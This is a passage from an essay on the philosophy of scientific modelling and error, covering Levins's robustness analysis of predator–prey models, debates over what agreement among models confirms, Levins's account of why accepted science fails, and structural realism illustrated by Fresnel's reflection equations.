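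|---|---|---|---|
| Volterra's equations | 100 → 140 | 100 → 80 | 1.00 → 0.57 |
| Prey level off at 400 | 100 → 140 | 75 → 52 | 0.75 → 0.37 |
| Prey level off at 400 and predators get full | 100 → 174 | 75 → 56 | 0.75 → 0.32 |

The direction of the change is the same in all three models, but the 40% figure is not. The endless cycles also disappear in both corrected models, where the populations return to equilibrium after a small disturbance. The cycles therefore depend on the faults in Volterra's equations, while the direction of the change does not, and he could not have told this from the equations alone.

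Räz proved the principle for a whole class of models. Suppose the prey's growth rate per head is *r* times some function *f*(*x*) of their number, *x*. At equilibrium, the ratio of predators to prey is then *rb f*(*x*)/*m*. Pesticide lowers *r* and raises *m*, both of which reduce the ratio. It also raises the equilibrium number of prey, because predators that die faster need more food to keep their numbers steady. If crowding slows the prey's growth or doesn't affect it, *f*(*x*) then falls or stays the same, so the ratio must fall.

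The proof also shows where the principle can fail. When prey are scarce, they may multiply faster per head as their numbers grow, so *f*(*x*) rises and may outweigh the other changes. Predators may also catch less when prey are abundant, because the prey are toxic or get in the way. Predators that die faster then need fewer prey around them, and the argument fails at an earlier step. The predators in the second row of the table need 140 prey after spraying, so they die out if the prey's numbers level off at 120 instead of 400. If the populations keep cycling, as they can when predators get full, their averages may differ from the equilibrium values, so the theorem may not hold for those averages.

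Agreement among models, however broad, cannot show what happened in the Adriatic. Egon Pearson disputed the fishery figures on statistical grounds in 1927, so Volterra may have explained something that never happened.

### Orzack and Sober's criticism, and Levins's reply

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober made a more general objection of this kind in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993). As Levins summarized it, their argument starts from several models that all imply the same result. If we know that one of the models is true, the result must be true. If we know that they are all false, or don't know whether any of them is true, their agreement does not establish the result. Levins had proposed his method for models that everyone knows to be false, so their agreement seems to prove nothing. The agreement is a fact about mathematics,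 and scientists need observations to learn about the world.

Orzack and Sober also complained that Levins had not explained what makes models independent. His 1966 paper does not define the term. Levins required the models to share a biological assumption, so they are clearly not independent in every respect.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that they had got the logic of the method wrong. They had treated each model as simply true or false, whereas he divided it into parts. Let *C* be the core that all the models share, *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on the parts that differ, and *R* the result. Biologists then show that

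- *C* and *V*₁ together imply *R*
- *C* and *V*₂ together imply *R*
- *C* and *V*₃ together imply *R*

It follows that *C* implies *R* as long as at least one of the *V*s is true. If the *V*s cover every possibility, *C* implies *R* on its own. They seldom do, but the wider the range they cover, the more confident biologists can be that *R* comes from the core rather than from a convenient simplification. Levins granted that "*C* usually implies *R*" would not excite a mathematician, but thought it might be good biology. In the predator example, *C* includes the assumption that predators eat more when there are more prey, and *R* is the shift towards the prey. The *V*s are assumptions about whether the prey population levels off and whether predators get full.

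Levins denied that he was offering a way to reach the truth without observation. Biologists use observations to choose the core model and its plausible variations, and later to test the predictions that follow. In between, they search for robust theorems to learn "how much we can get away with not knowing".

This is a good defence of the method, but it claims less than Levins's 1966 slogan, which said that agreement among models gives us "our truth". By 1993 he was claiming only that agreement shows what follows from the core, so anyone who wants to know whether *R* is true still needs evidence for *C*. He didn't define independence in the reply either, though he did say that the variable parts of the models should differ as widely as possible.

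The two sides also disagreed about the trade-off between generality, realism and precision. Orzack and Sober pointed out that biologists can make a growth equation more general by adding a term for crowding, since the old equation is the case where the new coefficient is zero. They defined realism similarly, by how many of the relevant variables a model includes. Levins replied that he had never said the three could not improve together. A poor model can improve in all three, he said, but they conflict when little room for improvement is left.

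Levins also rejected the idea that adding variables always makes a model more realistic. It is correct to say that plants need nutrients. Replacing "nutrients" with "zinc and magnesium" adds detail, but seems to imply that nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium don't matter. He added that the very large models of ecosystems, epidemics and the world economy had not made noticeably more precise predictions than simpler ones.

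### What agreement can confirm

Later philosophers mostly looked for a middle position. In 2006 Michael Weisberg divided robustness analysis into four steps. Scientists check whether several models share a result, identify the common structure that produces it, interpret that structure as a claim about the world, and then find out how much they can alter the models before the result fails. Weisberg held that this gives "low-level confirmation", or support for the claim that a piece of mathematics can adequately represent some feature of the world. Scientists still have to go to a particular lake or field to find out whether it has that feature.

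Aki Lehtinen agrees with Orzack and Sober about direct evidence for the result, but points out that a real model usually has many other results. Observations that confirm some of these may indirectly support the robust one as well. This seems right when the results depend on the same core. A successful prediction that depends on a different part of the model wouldn't support the robust result.

A result's robustness is also easy to overestimate. Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, found that the principle still holds when the parameter values or equations change, and even in computer simulations that follow individual animals. They then stated it for any system of one predator and one prey species in which more prey means more predators and more predators means fewer prey. Räz objected that this is too general, because it doesn't exclude prey that multiply faster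 as they become more numerous. The several models that Weisberg had used in 2006 also agreed because of what they had in common, though they had seemed to provide independent evidence. They were all of one type, for which Räz's theorem gives a single proof.

This need not be a problem for Levins, since he used several models only where he had no general proof. But it means that we learn very little from the number of models that agree until we know how they differ.

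### Robustness and survival

The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea well beyond mathematical models. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), he counted something as robust if scientists could detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. We trust that a table is there because we can both see and touch it, and few illusions would fool both senses in the same way.

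Wimsatt used the mathematics of reliability to explain why this works. If each step in a chain of reasoning has a 1% chance of error, a 50-step derivation has a 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, chance of being free of mistakes. But if scientists have three such derivations that are independent, the chance that all three contain a mistake is 0.39³, or about 6%. One mistake can invalidate a large part of a theory with few axioms and long derivations, however elegant the theory may look. Wimsatt preferred theories in which scientists can reach the same conclusion by several short routes.

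Wimsatt concluded from this that the most robust laws should be the most likely to last through a scientific revolution, because they keep some of their support when scientists reject one of the assumptions behind them. This answers the pessimist, who treats all the claims in a successful theory as equally likely to be rejected. But Wimsatt reached his conclusion by reasoning about the structure of theories, and did not check it against a sample of laws that had lasted or failed.

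The optical ether shows how hard such a check would be. Physicists used it in explaining many different effects, but the wave theory of light accounted for each of them, so the ether had much less independent support than it seemed to.

### Why independence matters

Agreement among models is much stronger evidence when the models are independent. Suppose we start with even odds on a hypothesis, and a model is three times as likely to support it if it is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 3). One supporting model raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If three models support the hypothesis independently, we multiply the odds by three each time and get 27 to 1, or 96%. But if the three agree only because they share an assumption, they count as one model and the odds are still 3 to 1. Ten more models with the same assumption would not raise them.

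Most real cases fall between these extremes, but even a modest risk of a shared error limits how strongly agreement among models can support a hypothesis. Suppose that if the hypothesis is false, there is a one in ten chance that a shared assumption makes every model support it. Unanimous support is then at most ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If we start from even odds, agreement can raise them to at most 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%, however many models agree.

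The calculation assumes that a single model's support counts as evidence. Anyone persuaded by Orzack and Sober will dispute the likelihood ratio of three rather than the multiplication. If a model is no more likely to support true hypotheses than false ones, its ratio is 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing, however many such models agree. A ratio of three has to be justified by evidence that the model's core is roughly right.

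Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, argues that probabilistic independence does not capture the kind of diversity that matters here. Schupbach instead favours the view that a new model is useful if it rules out a rival explanation of why the models agree. For example, a skeptic might suspect that the Volterra principle holds only because Volterra let the prey multiply without limit. A model in which the prey level off rules this out, while another model with unlimited prey would not. Schupbach's account is probably the best available answer to the complaint that Levins left independence undefined, although it only works for suspicions that somebody has thought of. It also fits what Levins did when he added genetics to his models of the niche.

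Biologists' models of group selection show what can happen otherwise. Group selection is natural selection among groups of organisms, in which some groups last longer or produce more new groups than others. By the 1970s most leading theorists thought it rarely mattered in evolution, and the mathematical models supported them. According to Wimsatt, Michael Wade then tested group selection on laboratory populations of flour beetles and found that it could overpower opposing selection among individuals.

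Wade went back to the twelve models to see what had gone wrong. They were by various biologists, some of whom were sympathetic to group selection, and they differed in many of their assumptions. But every model made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, and five models made all of them. Each of the five made group selection look weaker than it is. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups, which leaves out the larger part of the effect.

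The beetle experiments were done in a laboratory, so they show that group selection can be powerful but not how often it is powerful in nature. Still, they showed that agreement among the twelve models had been poor evidence. Wimsatt traced the models' shared assumptions to a habit of thinking of groups as mere collections of individuals, which even sympathetic biologists had not noticed in themselves. Levins also later wrote about the biases that scientists share.

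## Levins on why accepted science fails, 1979 to 2015

Levins spent decades trying to explain why able scientists who follow good methods still accept false claims. He did this mostly for political and general audiences: at the New York Marxist School in 1979, in his 1996 Edinburgh address, in a 2003 paper defending precaution in environmental policy, and in an interview published in 2015, the year before he died.

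Levins made a fairly modest claim about turnover. He said in Edinburgh that scientists are bound to be surprised and will eventually meet situations in which their old ideas fail. He did not say in Edinburgh, in the 1979 talk or in the 2015 interview that later scientists overturn most of what an earlier era accepted. Supporting that stronger claim would require counting successes as well as failures. In Edinburgh he discussed only public health, agriculture and the environment, which he chose because he thought science had failed there.

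### Why surprise is inevitable

Levins began with a problem about how anyone learns anything new. In Levins (1981), in *Class Science and Scientific Truth*, the printed text of the 1979 talk, he reasoned that if things were totally different from each other, nobody could use the known to study the unknown. If they were all alike, nobody would need to. So science is possible because things are similar, and necessary because they differ. By 1996 he had drawn a further conclusion, that surprise is inevitable. The argument runs roughly as follows:

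1. Scientists have to study new cases by treating them like familiar ones.
2. Some new cases differ from the familiar ones in ways that matter.
3. Scientists cannot always tell in advance which cases these are.
4. So they will sometimes rely on an accepted idea where it does not hold.

Levins did not state that scientists can't foresee every difference, but his argument depends on it, because they would allow for any difference they could foresee. In medical research, for example, scientists test drugs on rats in the hope that rats resemble people in the relevant respects. Rats often do, but researchers can find out where they don't only by going on to test people.

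All of this is hard to disagree with, but not much follows from it. An idea that fails in a new case may still hold in all the old ones, as Newton's equation does for slow bodies in weak gravity. The argument also doesn't show how often scientists will be surprised.

Levins also adopted the working hypothesis that "our scientific predecessors were just as smart as we are" and had good reasons for their wrong conclusions. If so, we can't assume that being cleverer protects us from similar mistakes. We may still be safer for other reasons. For example, a doctor with a microscope will make fewer mistakes about infection than an equally clever doctor without one.

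### Errors that testing misses

In *Whose Scientific Method?*, Levins (2003) described how scientists developed their methods for catching mistakes in response to particular kinds of error. They learned that one event can follow another without being caused by it, so they began to compare treated patients with untreated ones. They found that patients' expectations affect the results, so they stopped telling patients who was getting the new drug. Then they found that researchers' expectations matter too, so they stopped telling the researchers who dealt with the patients. Such precautions work well against dirty glassware, division by zero, wishful thinking and the biases of individual scientists, but much less well against a belief that a whole scientific community shares, because nobody in the community sees it as something to test.

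Levins gives an example of how this can happen even in a careful experiment. Suppose a trial compares a new drug with the standard treatment in patients who are all badly undernourished. If neither treatment can help people in that condition, the researchers will find no difference between the groups and may conclude that the drug is no better, although it might work well in people who have enough to eat. Other researchers can repeat the trial on similar patients and get the same result.

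The statistics of measurement show the same thing more exactly. Suppose 100 researchers measure a quantity whose true value is 50. Each makes a random error of about 10, and all their instruments read 5 too high. Random errors partly cancel, so the random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, here from 10 to 1. The shared error doesn't shrink, so the researchers will report about 55 ± 1 and feel sure that the answer is not 50. With 10,000 researchers, the reported margin would fall to 0.1, but the answer would still be about 5 too high.

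Levins usually had social causes in mind rather than faulty instruments. In 1979 he said that a science's ignorance is as much its product as its knowledge, and that class bias is clearest in the pattern of the two. People with similar backgrounds and employers tend to find the same questions interesting and the same possibilities too far-fetched to check. In 2003 he put more emphasis on commerce, which he thought led scientists to exaggerate the benefits of new products and play down the dangers. His worst example was the tobacco industry's concealment of the harm done by smoking, which differs from a shared bias because the companies knew the truth.

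If nobody in a community can see its shared biases, someone outside it has to look for them. Levins recommended asking people with practical experience, and gave the example of Fernando Boytel, a Cuban meteorologist who studied the winds of Oriente province. Boytel talked to charcoal makers, whose charcoal can turn to ash if the wind shifts, and to people who installed windmills on ranches. Peasants in one area told him that trees sometimes grow towards the wind. He found that trees grow away from the wind but towards the light, and that the light can have the stronger effect. The peasants had noticed something real but explained it wrongly, so Boytel needed both their observation and his own training.

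A charge of shared bias is weak on its own because anyone can make it against any consensus. A crank who rejects relativity can say that physicists all share the same prejudice. To support the charge, a critic has to identify the assumption that scientists shared and show that it led them to a wrong conclusion. Levins tried to do this in detail for one case.

### The expected decline of infectious disease

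In the 1970s, public health experts expected infectious disease to keep declining until chronic disease replaced it as the world's main health problem, a change they called the epidemiological transition. But malaria, tuberculosis, cholera and dengue came back, and doctors also had to deal with AIDS, Ebola, Lyme disease and Legionnaires' disease. Mestres, who introduced a collection of Levins's talks, says that in the 1990s Levins helped form a Harvard group on new and resurgent diseases, which rejected the idea that economic development would make infections disappear.

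In the Edinburgh address, Levins first asked why the forecast had seemed so plausible. Infectious disease had been declining for over a century. Smallpox was almost gone, tuberculosis was in retreat, and a vaccine had ended the yearly panic about polio. But he argued that a century or two is too short a record. Plague struck Europe while the Roman Empire was collapsing, subsided, and returned in the fourteenth century. In the two centuries after Columbus, epidemics, hunger and massacre together reduced the population of the Americas by as much as 90%. In *Paradojas en la ciencia general* (Levins 2007), he added the sweating sickness, which struck England several times and then vanished so completely that we still don't know what it was. A physician at the time could easily have credited medicine with ending it.

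The experts knew this history, but thought the modern world was too different for it to matter. They had some reason to think so, since no earlier society had antibiotics and we can learn little from the fourteenth century about a population that has them. But their argument depends heavily on the drugs continuing to work.

The experts expected medicine to outpace microbes because researchers were inventing new drugs, vaccines and tests, while microbes still had only mutation and recombination, the reshuffling of genes. Levins thought they badly underestimated natural selection, because a drug that kills most microbes favours the few it can't kill. Suppose one bacterium in a million is resistant, and each course of treatment kills 99.9% of the others. The first course leaves about 1,000 ordinary bacteria and one resistant one. If they grow back to a million in the same proportions, a second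 course leaves about 1,000 of each. If they grow back again, a third course leaves about 1,000 resistant bacteria for every ordinary one. Real infections are messier, partly because the immune system kills many of the survivors, but selection still favours resistance.

Microbes can also pick up genes from other species, and some resist drugs that doctors have not yet used on them. Foster and Clark (2023), in *The Dialectical Ecologist*, explain that some "new" antibiotics hardly differed from older ones, so microbes that had adapted to the old drug could also resist the new one.

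Farmers had already seen pests become resistant to pesticides, so medical researchers could have learned about the problem from agriculture. Levins blamed the separation between disciplines. In the 2003 paper he described a related mistake about disease-carrying insects. Experts had assumed that a chemical that kills insects in a bottle would control them outdoors, but there the spray may also kill the insects' predators, as in the Volterra example.

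The experts' remaining argument was that economic development would end poverty, so every country would be able to afford modern medicine. People would also live longer, and since most infectious diseases attack children, an older population would be less vulnerable. Levins thought experts had accepted this without examining it because, during the Cold War, they could dismiss any challenge as enemy propaganda. In reply, he pointed to the growing gap between rich and poor, both between countries and within them. This is the weakest of his rebuttals, because the gap can grow while the poor get healthier. He needed evidence about how many poor people were dying of infections.

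### Was the forecast overturned?

Foster and Clark cite the COVID-19 pandemic in support of Levins. The pandemic refutes the view that the age of epidemics was over, but not the milder view that infections cause a smaller share of deaths than they used to, since new diseases can appear while that share falls. Foster and Clark themselves say that the theory of the epidemiological transition persists. Experts seem to have dropped the strongest version of the claim and kept a milder one, so this is not a clear case of an overturned claim.

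Levins also disputed the milder version. In the 2003 paper, he wrote that infections had been causing a growing share of all deaths since the mid-1980s, even in developed countries and even excluding AIDS. He gave no figures for this claim, and it does not cover the years since 2003. The share can also rise without more people dying of infections. Suppose that infections cause 10 of the 100 deaths in a town one year, and that better treatment of heart disease then prevents 20 of the other 90. Infections now cause 10 of 80 deaths, so their share has risen from 10% to 12.5%.

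Levins wanted to replace the doctrine with the rule that large changes in society, climate, land use or population movements bring new disease problems. In one of his examples, retold by Foster and Clark, people in South America cleared forest to grow grain. The seeds and grasses attracted rodents, while the coyotes, owls and snakes that ate rodents became fewer. As the rodents multiplied, they moved into warehouses and homes and brought their diseases with them. The mechanism is convincing, but the general rule is hard to test. Some large change is always under way somewhere, so almost any new disease would appear to confirm the rule.

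Most of the detailed science behind the forecast survived. The polio vaccine still prevents polio, and penicillin still kills bacteria that have not become resistant to it. Levins said that whenever a new disease appeared, researchers quickly worked out what caused it and how it spread. The experts went wrong when they combined many sound findings into a forecast for the whole world. Levins saw the same pattern in agriculture, where scientists knew how to raise yields with machinery and chemicals and wrongly concluded that higher yields would end hunger.

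Levins advised planning for being wrong. Plant breeders can often give a crop complete protection against one type of disease by adding a single gene, but the protection lasts only until the disease organism overcomes it. Resistance that depends on many genes protects against a wide range of threats and lasts longer, because a disease organism would have to change in too many ways at once to overcome it. Levins wanted public health and environmental policy to provide similarly broad and lasting protection, including against diseases and poisons nobody had predicted. He also wanted regulators to ask whether a product is necessary before they ask how much of it is safe. These precautions make sense even if science is usually right, as long as a rare mistake could do enormous damage.

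### What Levins thought science gets right

In the 1979 talk, Levins said that all science is "class science", meaning that the ruling class has a large say in which problems scientists study and what they accept as a good solution. He also said that science discovers truths about the world, and he rejected the view that scientific theories are just inventions for befuddling the masses.

One of his examples was Greek geometry. He described the Pythagoreans as conservative, slave-owning landowners who were unsettled by trade and migration, and who liked geometry because its truths never change. He thought their contempt for manual work explained why they allowed only a straightedge and compass in their constructions. This is speculative, but his main point doesn't depend on it. Pythagoras's theorem, *a*² + *b*² = *c*², outlived the Pythagoreans and became a starting point for analytic geometry,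 in which each point has numerical coordinates. The distance between two points there is

√((*x*₂ − *x*₁)² + (*y*₂ − *y*₁)²)

which is the theorem applied to a triangle whose short sides run along the axes. Mathematicians kept the result and gave up the old restrictions on how to do geometry.

He was less careful about trisecting the angle. The Greeks could not divide every angle into three equal parts with straightedge and compass, and Levins said the problem becomes trivial once we can measure the angle and divide by three. But measurement is only approximate, and the Greeks wanted an exact construction. Mathematicians have since proved that no exact method works for every angle under the Greek rules, and being able to measure angles does not change that result.

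Levins treated Newton's physics in a similar way. He thought it suited an age of merchants and artillery, when people cared a lot about moving things from place to place. The equations were "not a lie" as descriptions of moving objects, but in his view the larger picture was a lie, because it made changes in the position of unchanging objects the most important events. He was criticising a view of what matters, which measurements of Mercury's orbit could not settle. Physicists gave up parts of Newton's theory for other reasons.

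After the talk, someone in the audience suggested that science might have an objective core that class prejudice distorts only from outside. Levins disagreed. He said that class shapes the truths of science as well as the falsehoods, so nobody can simply remove the bias and keep the rest. He added that a class viewpoint does not by itself make a claim true or false. This seems right, but it means that we can't tell from a theory's origins whether it will last.

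By 1996 academics were arguing fiercely about how far society shapes scientific results, in what people called the science wars. The journal Social Text (1996) printed an essay by Levins on science and antiscience in the same issue as a paper by the physicist Alan Sokal, who then revealed that the paper was a hoax. In his Edinburgh address that year, Levins criticised conservatives who used the fallibility of science as an excuse not to distinguish "the relatively true from the dreadfully wrong". He agreed with them that science is fallible and shaped by society, but denied that this makes all theories equally doubtful.

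### Why Levins trusted climate science

In the 2003 paper, Levins gave some idea of how he drew that distinction. He was confident that the climate was changing because the evidence was so varied. Thermometers showed warming, glaciers were retreating, icecaps were melting, and plants and animals were moving uphill and northwards. Scientists had reconstructed earlier climates from ice cores, tree rings and pollen, and could explain the warming by the build-up of greenhouse gases. Critics could raise technical objections to each kind of evidence, but he found the whole overwhelming. The reasoning resembles his earlier defence of robust models, except that the agreement is among observations rather than models.

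The experts' forecast about infectious disease also rested on several arguments, from history, drugs and economics, and was still wrong. Levins did not compare the two cases directly, but there is a reasonable argument for trusting the climate evidence more. The experts all assumed that recent trends would continue, with infections declining, drugs working and countries getting richer. Much of the climate evidence consists of changes that have already happened, and a faulty thermometer cannot make a glacier retreat or a plant move uphill. It would take many unrelated mistakes to produce the same false impression of warming.

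People can still misjudge what varied evidence supports. In the same paper, Levins argued similarly that a cancer epidemic had environmental causes. He cited the growth of the oil industry and of pesticide use, clusters of cancer around particular industries, the rise in smoking, differences between generations of immigrants, and laboratory studies. The differences between generations suggest that surroundings or habits affect cancer, but neither this evidence nor the evidence about smoking is specific to pesticides. The list is good evidence that cancer is not purely hereditary, but weaker evidence that any particular chemical causes it, apart from tobacco smoke.

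### Lysenko and the injustice hypothesis

Levins had another test for bad theories. In Edinburgh he proposed that "all theories are wrong which promote, justify or tolerate injustice". The mistake might lie in the data, the interpretation or the application, and looking for it would lead people to the truth. He still called this a working hypothesis in 2015. It fits a childhood memory he recounted in *Vivir la tesis 11*. On his first day at school, his grandmother told him to learn everything the teachers could teach him but not to believe all of it. She knew about the race science of 1930s Germany and the eugenic arguments then popular in the United States.

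This has some merit as advice. When powerful people like a conclusion, anyone who criticises it may lose funding or a job, so its errors are likely to survive longer. It makes sense to look for errors in such conclusions first. The claim is much harder to defend as a general law, because Levins counted a wrong application as a way for a theory to be wrong. Any true theory would then fail the test once somebody used it for an unjust purpose.

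Genetics is the obvious difficulty. Eugenicists appealed to Gregor Mendel's account of inheritance, in which parents pass on separate units that we now call genes. Mendel's account was largely right, but the eugenicists were wrong to think it justified their treatment of the poor. Someone who understands genetics can separate the theory from its misuse, while a teenager who knows only that unjust people appeal to the theory cannot tell which to reject.

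As a teenager, Levins preferred the wrong theory of heredity, though he did not say that eugenics was the reason. In *Approaching Science From Asymmetry, Irregularity and Subversion*, Levins (2015) recalled having been "an eager Lysenkoist for several years". Trofim Lysenko led a Soviet campaign against Mendel's genetics and claimed that organisms could pass on characteristics acquired during their lives. His followers, backed by the Communist Party, set Soviet genetics back by about a generation. Levins had learned Mendel's genetics at school and found it rigid, while Lysenko seemed to connect heredity with development more fluidly and appealed to the Marxist philosophy that Levins already loved.

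Levins eventually stopped supporting Lysenko for two reasons. He decided that Lysenko had misused the philosophy to force disastrous conclusions on science. He had also come to see the origin of species as a problem about populations, whereas Lysenko treated it as a problem about how individuals develop. The second reason was good biology and did not depend on any judgment about injustice.

Levins and his longtime collaborator, the geneticist Richard Lewontin, addressed the Lysenko episode directly. In *Getting Started on Lysenkoism*, Young (1978) praised their 1976 essay for going beyond the usual story of politics intruding on science. In *The Dialectical Biologist* (1985), they wrote that Marxists who did not examine their failures would repeat them. They described their philosophy, dialectical materialism, as a set of warning signs against theories that are too narrow or rigid. It leads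 biologists to expect things to change and affect each other, and to be suspicious of anything that looks fixed.

The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who had himself been strongly influenced by Marxism, reviewed the book in the London Review of Books and found this inadequate. The warning signs counted against Mendel's genetics, in which genes affected an organism's development but its development did not alter them. To Marxists of the time, including Maynard Smith, this looked suspiciously one-sided. In 1950 he did an experiment on how fruit flies adjust to temperature, hoping to find that they passed on the adjustments they had acquired, but they did not. Biologists resolved the puzzle once they understood the structure of genes. Information passes from genes to proteins and not back again, much as a record player can play a record but cannot make one if you sing into the loudspeaker.

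Levins and Lewontin answered that dialectical philosophy, properly understood, is compatible with genetics. Maynard Smith said this may be so, but that people can always argue afterward that the right use of a philosophy would have led to the right answer. Most Marxists had been on the wrong side while the question was still open.

This is a strong objection to the warning signs, and it applies equally to the injustice hypothesis. Both the signs and the hypothesis are easiest to apply once we know which theory was wrong. Lysenko's case also shows that a group of scientists can share a bias in favour of ideas that seem progressive. Levins could accept that, since he warned in 1979 that even a rising class has blind spots, and that people trying to meet urgent needs may be impatient with theory.

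Maynard Smith did not conclude that scientists should avoid philosophy. He thought that Karl Pearson, a statistician who wanted science to stick closely to observations, had been just as wrong about genetics for different philosophical reasons. No philosophy can guarantee that a scientist will back the right theory, although some make it easier to correct mistakes. A philosophy can apparently still be a good source of ideas, even if it is an unreliable way to judge them. Maynard Smith called Levins a rare example of a scientist whose work had gained from holding a philosophy, and praised his attempt to build simple models with robust conclusions.

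### Causes of error and a track record

The pessimistic induction starts from past failures in science, which Laudan listed without needing to explain why scientists had believed the discarded theories. Levins gave reasons why scientists go wrong, and his argument did not depend on how often they do. The philosopher Kyle Stanford later combined the two approaches, arguing from the historical record that scientists regularly fail to think of the theories that will replace their own.

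The difference protects Levins from some of the usual replies. Realists can say that ancient medicine was immature, or that Laudan's list is a poor sample of past science, but neither point affects his claim that testing misses shared assumptions. Still, his argument supports only the weaker conclusion that some accepted claims will fail, and it doesn't establish how many. Suppose scientists accept 1,000 claims and each has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will fail is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Surprise is then practically certain, although we should expect 990 of the claims to last. If each claim had an 80% chance of failing, surprise would also be practically certain, but we should expect only 200 to last.

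His account is more useful for judging where failures are likely. In Edinburgh, Levins contrasted engineering with medicine and ecology. The parts of a spacecraft behave in the laboratory much as they will after assembly. Microbes, patients and health services change in response to each other, so studying one of them alone may not show how they will behave together. On this view, we should worry more about a forecast for a whole society than about a measurement of one of its parts. The most impressive failures Laudan cites came from physics and chemistry and concerned what the world is made of, so someone who shares Levins's worries about public health still needs a separate argument to doubt electrons.

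Levins also did not share the pessimistic induction's assumption that today's science is about as reliable as past science. He thought scientists can find and correct a shared bias, which would make their later work more reliable. But he thought commercial pressure was making science more sophisticated in the laboratory and less rational as a whole. If he was right, biologists today may know far more than their predecessors about how a pesticide kills an insect, yet be no better at predicting its effects on the countryside.

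## What survives when a theory is replaced

Levins thought that a result such as Pythagoras's theorem could outlast the outlook of the people who discovered it. From 1989 on, several writers argued more broadly, against the pessimists, that scientists keep much of a theory when they replace it, but they disagreed about which parts.

### How wrong the flat Earth was

In *The Relativity of Wrong* (1989), the biochemist and science writer Isaac Asimov replied to a student of English literature. Asimov had been pleased to live in a century that had worked out the basic rules of the universe. The student objected that people in earlier centuries had felt just as sure and had been wrong. Asimov answered that some mistakes are much bigger than others. The Earth is neither flat nor a perfect sphere, but thinking that these two ideas are equally wrong is a worse mistake than believing either one.

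He compared ideas about the Earth's shape by how far the ground curves away from a straight, level line in one mile. On a flat Earth it would not curve. On a sphere 25,000 miles around, it drops about 8 inches. Newton argued that a spinning Earth must bulge at the equator, and eighteenth-century surveys confirmed it. In 1958 data from the satellite Vanguard I showed that the bulge is slightly larger south of the equator, and newspapers called the Earth pear-shaped.

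| Shape of the Earth | Drop in one mile | Size of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | |
| Sphere | 8 inches | 8 inches |
| Flattened sphere | 7.973 to 8.027 inches | up to 0.027 inches |
| Slightly pear-shaped | almost the same | millionths of an inch |

The correction for flattening was about 300 times smaller than the correction for roundness, and the correction for the pear shape was thousands of times smaller still. Given how much the corrections have shrunk, we should not expect scientists to conclude next century that the Earth has a radically different shape.

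Measuring over a single mile does make the flat-Earth theory look more accurate than it was. The drop due to curvature grows with the square of the distance, so it is about 67 feet over ten miles and more than a mile over a hundred. Asimov acknowledged that the difference adds up, and that nobody can map a large region or navigate an ocean accurately without allowing for it.

The Earth's shape also suits Asimov's argument especially well, because we can express each mistake as a length. Asimov thought the lesson was general. He wrote that even revolutions usually grow out of small refinements, because a theory that needed more than that would never have lasted. One of his examples was Copernicus, who put the Sun, rather than the Earth, at the centre of the planets. Astronomers had kept the Earth-centred system for so long because it gave fairly good positions for the planets. But a theory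 can predict the position of Mars almost correctly and still be completely wrong about which bodies orbit which. Asimov therefore gave good reasons to expect accurate predictions to last, but weaker reasons to expect explanations to last.

### Equations that outlive their explanations

Poincaré had accepted that explanations often fail, and looked to the equations for what lasts. His main example was Fresnel's theory of light. Fresnel believed that light was a sideways vibration of the ether, a regular lattice of tiny molecules that pulled and pushed on each other (Darrigol 2012, *Poincaré's Light*). Maxwell's theory later described light as changing electric and magnetic fields. Poincaré said that Fresnel's equations were as true as ever, and that physicists now used the name "electric current" for what they had called "motion". He thought both names stood for images that we substitute for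 the real objects, "which Nature will hide for ever from our eyes".

The philosopher John Worrall revived this idea in 1989. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), he wanted to respect both the main argument for realism and the main argument against it. Structural realism is the view that the mathematical relations in a successful theory tend to survive even when its account of what exists does not. If so, the ether theory succeeded because its equations were right, and physicists' later rejection of the ether gives us no reason to doubt today's equations.

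Fresnel's equations for reflection show how this can happen. When light strikes glass, some of it bounces back. Let *i* be the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and *r* the angle between that line and the ray inside the glass. If the incoming wave has height 1, the reflected wave has height

*R* = −sin(*i* − *r*) / sin(*i* + *r*)

for light that vibrates parallel to the surface, and

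*R* = tan(*i* − *r*) / tan(*i* + *r*)

for light that vibrates in the plane containing the two rays.

Fresnel reached the sine formula from two conditions. Let *T* be the height of the wave that enters the glass, and *n* the glass's refractive index, which is the factor by which it slows light compared with air. The ether on the two sides of the surface has to move together, so

1 + *R* = *T*

The energy arriving at the surface must also equal the energy leaving it. Fresnel supposed that the ether in glass is denser than the ether in air but equally stiff, which gives

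cos *i* (1 − *R*²) = *n* cos *r* *T*²

Dividing this by the first equation leaves

cos *i* (1 − *R*) = *n* cos *r* *T*

In Maxwell's theory there is no solid to vibrate. But the part of the electric field that runs along the surface has to be the same on both sides, so again 1 + *R* = *T*. The magnetic field along the surface also has to match, and in suitable units it is *n* times as strong as the electric field in the glass. That gives cos *i* (1 − *R*) = *n* cos *r* *T*, exactly as before. Eliminating *T* from the two equations, we get

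*R* = (cos *i* − *n* cos *r*) / (cos *i* + *n* cos *r*)

The law of refraction, sin *i* = *n* sin *r*, turns this into Fresnel's sine formula. The tangent formula follows in the same way, with the electric and magnetic fields exchanging roles.

Fresnel and a modern physicist would agree on all of the following results. If light falls straight onto the glass, both angles are zero and *R* = (1 − *n*) / (1 + *n*). For glass with an index of 1.5, this is −0.2. Brightness depends on the square of the wave's height, so the surface reflects 4% of the light. At an angle of about 56 degrees, the tangent formula gives zero and the glass reflects only light that vibrates parallel to its surface, so photographers can remove the glare from a shop window with a polarizing filter.

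Worrall admitted that this example is unusually neat. Physicists more often keep old equations only as limiting cases, as they did with Newton's law of gravity. Chemists have also kept relations that were not equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that believers in phlogiston classed burning, breathing and the calcination of metals (heating them until they turn to powder) as one kind of process, and the smelting of ore as its reverse. Lavoisier kept this classification when he rejected phlogiston.

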